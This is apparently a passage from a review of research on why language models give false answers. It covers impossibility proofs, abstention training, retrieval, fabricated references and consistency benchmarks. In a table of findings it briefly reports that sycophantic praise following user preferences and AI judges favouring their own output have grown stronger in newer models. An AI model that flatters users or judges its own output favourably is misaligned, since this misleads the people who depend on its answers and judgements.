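Detection may work on more kinds of error than the interventions do. Obeso and colleagues' probes also flagged wrong answers to maths problems, although they were trained only on invented names and similar details. But a wrong answer in maths can come from a miscalculation or an overlooked condition, and the probes don't distinguish between them. A direct test for overlooked conditions would compare a model's activity when it applies a condition with its activity when it leaves the same condition out, then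 amplify the difference to see whether the model applies the condition.

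## Whether these failures can be eliminated

Better training, outside documents and changes to a model's internal activity can all reduce false answers, but none has eliminated them. Some researchers argue that nothing can, and several have published proofs. How far a proof applies to real models depends mainly on its definition of hallucination.

### A truth that every listed model gets wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any text as input and returns another text after a finite time. They assume a ground truth *f* that gives exactly one correct output *f*(*s*) for every input *s*. A model *h* hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i* of its training, there is some input *s* for which

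*h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*)

One wrong output is therefore enough. "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, unless it happens to be the one correct output.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The list can be infinite, but a program must be able to generate it.
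2. List all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Make a table of every model's output for every input.
4. Define the truth so that *f*(*s*ᵢ) differs from what *h*ᵢ outputs for *s*ᵢ.

Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. For example, *h*₀ is wrong about *s*₀, and *h*₁ is wrong about *s*₁. The table shows this with made-up outputs. The first truth adds 1 to each number on the diagonal.

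| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of *h*₀ | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Output of *h*₁ | 4 | **1** | 0 |
| Output of *h*₂ | 3 | 7 | **5** |
| First truth | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Second truth | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single error per model might not matter, so Xu and colleagues also construct a truth that, for each input *s*ᵢ, differs from the outputs of all the models up to *h*ᵢ. The last row uses the smallest whole number that none of those models outputs. Model *h*₀ is wrong about every input, *h*₁ about every input from *s*₁ onwards, and every model on the list about infinitely many inputs.

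The versions of a single model at each stage of training also form a list, so for any computable model there is a ground-truth function that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in real models too, because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one.

That last step is less well supported than the proof itself. The truth in the proof is constructed to contradict the listed models, but a program outside the list can compute it by filling in the table and changing the outputs, and so get everything right. The theorem shows that no single model would be right under every possible truth, but not that a model has to be wrong about the facts of our world. For example, a program that reads a timetable correctly "hallucinates" only with respect to some other truth under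 which that reading is wrong.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) first strengthen the negative result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove there is a single truth that every possible language model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, even if each input can have several acceptable outputs. No program can compute that truth, since such a program would itself be a model that makes no errors.

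They then argue that this has little practical importance, because infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose users send input number *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the first input arrives half the time, the second a quarter, and so on. A model that is wrong about every input from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that it fails on a user's input is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

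The paper's main theorem states that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The paper concludes that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

This answers the claim of inevitability but offers no practical remedy. The theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so it can't rely on a model generalising from one input to another. Without generalisation, training would have to include nearly every likely input, and a 27-character alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Real models need far less data because they generalise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how well.

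### A conflict inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines what it knows. The paper describes this as an auction in which parts of the model, such as attention heads, hold different pieces of knowledge and compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

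- Each part truthfully reports what it knows.
- The answer is no more confident than the parts' knowledge justifies.
- Every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can always satisfy all four. There are three theorems, each with its own assumptions.

| Setting | When the conflict arises |
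|---|---|
| Separate parts with private knowledge | All the parts hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it |
| Parts that each give probabilities | Two parts give different probabilities to the token that actually occurs |
| A simplified transformer, the design behind most language models | Always, under the paper's chosen way of counting confidence |

The second theorem rests on Jensen's inequality. For example, suppose two parts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the token that occurs, and the penalty for a forecast is −log *p*. Their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging the forecasts first gives a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. The combined forecast therefore has a lower penalty than its parts have on average. If the parts agree, the two penalties are equal.

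The size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into parts, and a different accounting rule can remove the conflict in the third setting. More importantly, Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and says that the theorems don't prove that any output must be false. A correct guess would still violate the second property.

The paper's own example shows how far this is from the usual meaning. A model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it has none about the outcome. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second answer irritating and unsatisfying. But that answer is true, includes all the information the model has about the talks, and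 invents nothing, so it is the right answer by the standard of factual coherence.

### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study invented content more directly. The bound from facts that appear once in training applies to models that imitate the frequencies in their training text. Das and Srivastava extend the statistical work behind that bound and ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating if it stopped imitating those frequencies.

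Their answer depends on "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement its training data doesn't contain. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. A model that only repeats its training data can't produce a false statement, because the framework assumes that all of that data is true.

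The result follows from assuming that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that the training data doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true. If one unseen statement in a million is true and the model has no way to identify which, almost any new statement it generates will be false. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for reasoning, where a new statement can follow from known ones. A model that has never seen the sum 4,817 + 2,956 can still work it out, and a model given a timetable can correctly answer a new question about which train to take.

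### How much a system that never errs can answer

Under most definitions of hallucination, though not Xu and colleagues', a system can avoid it by always abstaining. That system would be useless, so the more interesting question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) answered the question of whether these failures can be eliminated when a system answers yes-or-no questions in mathematics and logic. The system may reply "yes", "no" or "abstain". It is sound if it never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", and it covers a set of questions if it never abstains on them. The limit on systems that can't abstain has been known since the 1930s. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a program forced to answer all such questions must get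 some wrong.

The new part concerns systems that can abstain. Take the usual axioms of whole-number arithmetic. Some sentences are provable from them, some are refutable, and some are neither. Suppose a program always replies in a finite time, answers "yes" to every provable sentence and answers "no" to every refutable one. It may do anything with the rest. Let *S* be the set of sentences to which it answers "yes". Then:

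- *S* contains every provable sentence.
- *S* contains no refutable sentence.
- A program can determine whether a sentence belongs to *S*, simply by running the system.

No such set exists, by a classical theorem. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some sentences that have a proof or a refutation. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a list of answers could fill any finite number of gaps.

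This limit depends on the requirement to reply in a finite time. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it finds one. It would never be wrong and would eventually settle every sentence that the axioms settle, but it would run forever on the others. During a search, it could not determine whether the search was hopeless or just long. Imamura shows that for some harder sets of questions, the limit holds even if the program is allowed to run forever.

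The theorem doesn't apply to many subjects. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, there is an algorithm that answers every question correctly. There is also one for any finite set of questions, since a table can hold the answers. Imamura also points out that the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't estimate how often a deployed model hallucinates.

### Which failures the proofs cover

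| Proof | What counts as a failure | Which of the three failures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any output other than the correct one | All three, without distinguishing them |
| Karpowicz | More confidence than the model's parts justify | Mainly invention, though the answer may be true |
| Das and Srivastava | A statement that isn't among the facts | Invention |
| Imamura | A wrong "yes" or "no" | Any that produces a wrong answer in a formal subject |

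None of these proofs shows that a model must overlook a condition or misread a short text. A simple program given the right facts could answer the drifting boat, car wash and Sunday timetable questions, so the limits of computation don't prevent a model from answering them correctly. The theoretical case that invention is unavoidable is stronger, because a model can't work out a fact it lacks. But it can still abstain, and the practical problem is getting it to do so at the right times.

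### Training a model to abstain

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong answer. Either the model could have reached the right answer but made a mistake on the way, or it can't answer the question. Abstaining is appropriate only in the second case, so the method trains the model to reason, judge whether its reasoning is reliable, and then give a final answer or say "I don't know".

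Besides rewarding correct answers and the right format, the training gives the model a point for judging the draft answer accurately and takes one away for judging it inaccurately. It also includes a reward for abstention, which depends on the results of all 16 of the model's attempts at each question.

| Result of the 16 attempts | Reward for a right answer | Reward for "I don't know" | Reward for a wrong answer |
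|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| None right | not applicable | +1 | 0 |

Across several models, REIN reduced Huang and colleagues' measure of hallucination by 58% to 72% relative to the base models, and the trained models still answered 86% to 91% of the questions on average. However, this measure is the share of wrong answers that the model rated as reliable, so a model could improve on it without giving fewer wrong answers, by rating more of them as unreliable.

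The published results can also be used to calculate how many answers were wrong. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four tests, two on mathematics and two on common sense and school science.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Standard chat version | 70.8% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 63.6% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
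| Training to judge its reasoning only | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| REIN | 71.5% | 18.9% | 9.6% |

Wrong answers fell by 46% compared with the base model and by 35% compared with the standard chat version. These are large reductions, but this model's hallucination measure fell by more, 72%. Adding the reward for abstention removed about nine wrong answers per 100 questions and lost less than one right answer, compared with training only the judgement. Prompting the model to abstain removed nearly as many wrong answers, but it also lost about seven right ones per 100 compared with the chat version.

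Abstention training still leaves many errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model abstained on 16.5% of questions and answered another 32.6% wrongly. The reward may contribute to this, because the model loses a point for abstaining even if only one of its 16 attempts is right, when a single answer would be wrong about 94% of the time. That rule suits a tutor better than a medical adviser. A developer who wanted fewer errors could penalize abstaining only when more of the attempts are right.

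The two models with detailed results have only 7 and 8 billion parameters. The tests also contain few of the traps described earlier, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way would notice that a boat is drifting.

### What retrieval and self-checking leave uncorrected

Many systems try to correct errors instead of abstaining, either by having the model check its own work or by retrieving documents for it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers need retrieval and human checks because of Xu and colleagues' proof that no computable model can rid itself of hallucination. But a model connected to a fixed database is also a program, so the proof applies to it too. The better argument for retrieval is that a document can contain facts the model never learned.

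Self-checking often fails because the check relies on the same abilities as the answer. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models without outside feedback often missed their own errors or replaced right answers with wrong ones. In an extreme case, GPT-4 solved fewer graph-colouring problems after criticising its own answers. A model that has taken "drifting" to mean "travelling" may well read it the same way when it checks its answer. Training a model to judge its own answers helps, but after REIN training Qwen2.5-7B still judged 15% of its wrong answers on MATH to be reliable.

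Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but the retrieved document may be wrong or out of date. For this reason, Karpowicz distinguishes between whether the evidence supports an answer and whether the answer is true. A program can in some cases check whether an answer follows from a set of accepted evidence, but somebody outside the model has to choose what counts as evidence. An answer that passes the check can still be false, for instance if it follows from last year's timetable, and a true answer can fail because the evidence doesn't mention it.

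The model can also misread what it retrieves, as when it cites a real web page for a claim the page doesn't contain. Retrieval does little to keep a model from overlooking a condition, because the question already states or implies everything the model needs. Additional documents may even make this failure more likely by adding distractors. Prompts that make the model restate the task address the failure more directly, though with mixed results.

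Human checking doesn't reliably catch these failures either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Moderators of preprints and scientific journals caught only a fraction of them, although whether a reference exists is among the easiest things to check.

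### Old findings on new models

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measured whether particular failures are disappearing in practice, which proofs and remedies don't show. The study used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, to repeat the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, and fitted a trend to each effect.

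A relative effect of 1 means the behaviour is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. A finding has "expired" if the trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less.

| Verdict in September 2026 | Share of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% | Fabricated citations, missing facts in the middle of long contexts, abandoning right answers when challenged |
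| Weakened | 34% | Invented names of software packages, false statements about niche subjects, trouble with instructions given over several turns |
| Persists | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 6% | Praise that follows the user's preference, AI judges' preference for their own output |

In a 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the results, describes the best models' rate of fake references as at or near zero.

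This is consistent with Yin's count because the papers in that audit date from 2025 and earlier, when people used older models, and many authors don't use the best model available. Even a low fabrication rate can also produce many false references if enough people use the models.

Invented claims about niche subjects have persisted longer than fabricated citations, as one would expect if models invent most where their training data is thin. Models have also become much better at finding a fact in a long text, but they are still weak at keeping track of instructions over a long conversation.

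An "expired" failure can still do harm. If the effect is a simple error rate, a rate of 55% would count as expired once it fell to 11%, and a finding can expire even though some individual models still show the behaviour strongly. Queen and Zou also reused published experiments, so newer models may have seen some of the prompts in training. As the altered riddles show, a model can learn the answer to a famous question and still have the weakness that the question exposed.

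### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can also be right most of the time and still fail unpredictably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with a Google DeepMind test released in November 2026. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing four closely related versions of an easy task. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Other prompts test arithmetic, common sense and whether the model follows instructions that forbid something it would normally write.

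The test compares three measures:

- Single-attempt accuracy is the usual score, the share of answers that are right.
- The ceiling measures whether the model can solve the tasks in a family at all when it gets four attempts.
- The floor is the share of families in which the model is right on every attempt at every version.

The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. Their ceiling was 100%, meaning they could solve every family, but their floor, the share of families they solved without any mistakes, was only 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Their failures therefore came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. The gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest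 floor, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra still made at least one mistake in each of about ten of the 136 families.

The figures also suggest that the errors are concentrated in certain families. Each family has 16 answers, from four attempts at each of four versions. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), but the actual average is 85.8%.

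Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in four attempts. They also favoured tasks on which a failure would look absurd.

A high floor is also a poor indicator of whether a model invents facts. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on these easy questions, but its guess rate on AA-Omniscience was 59%.
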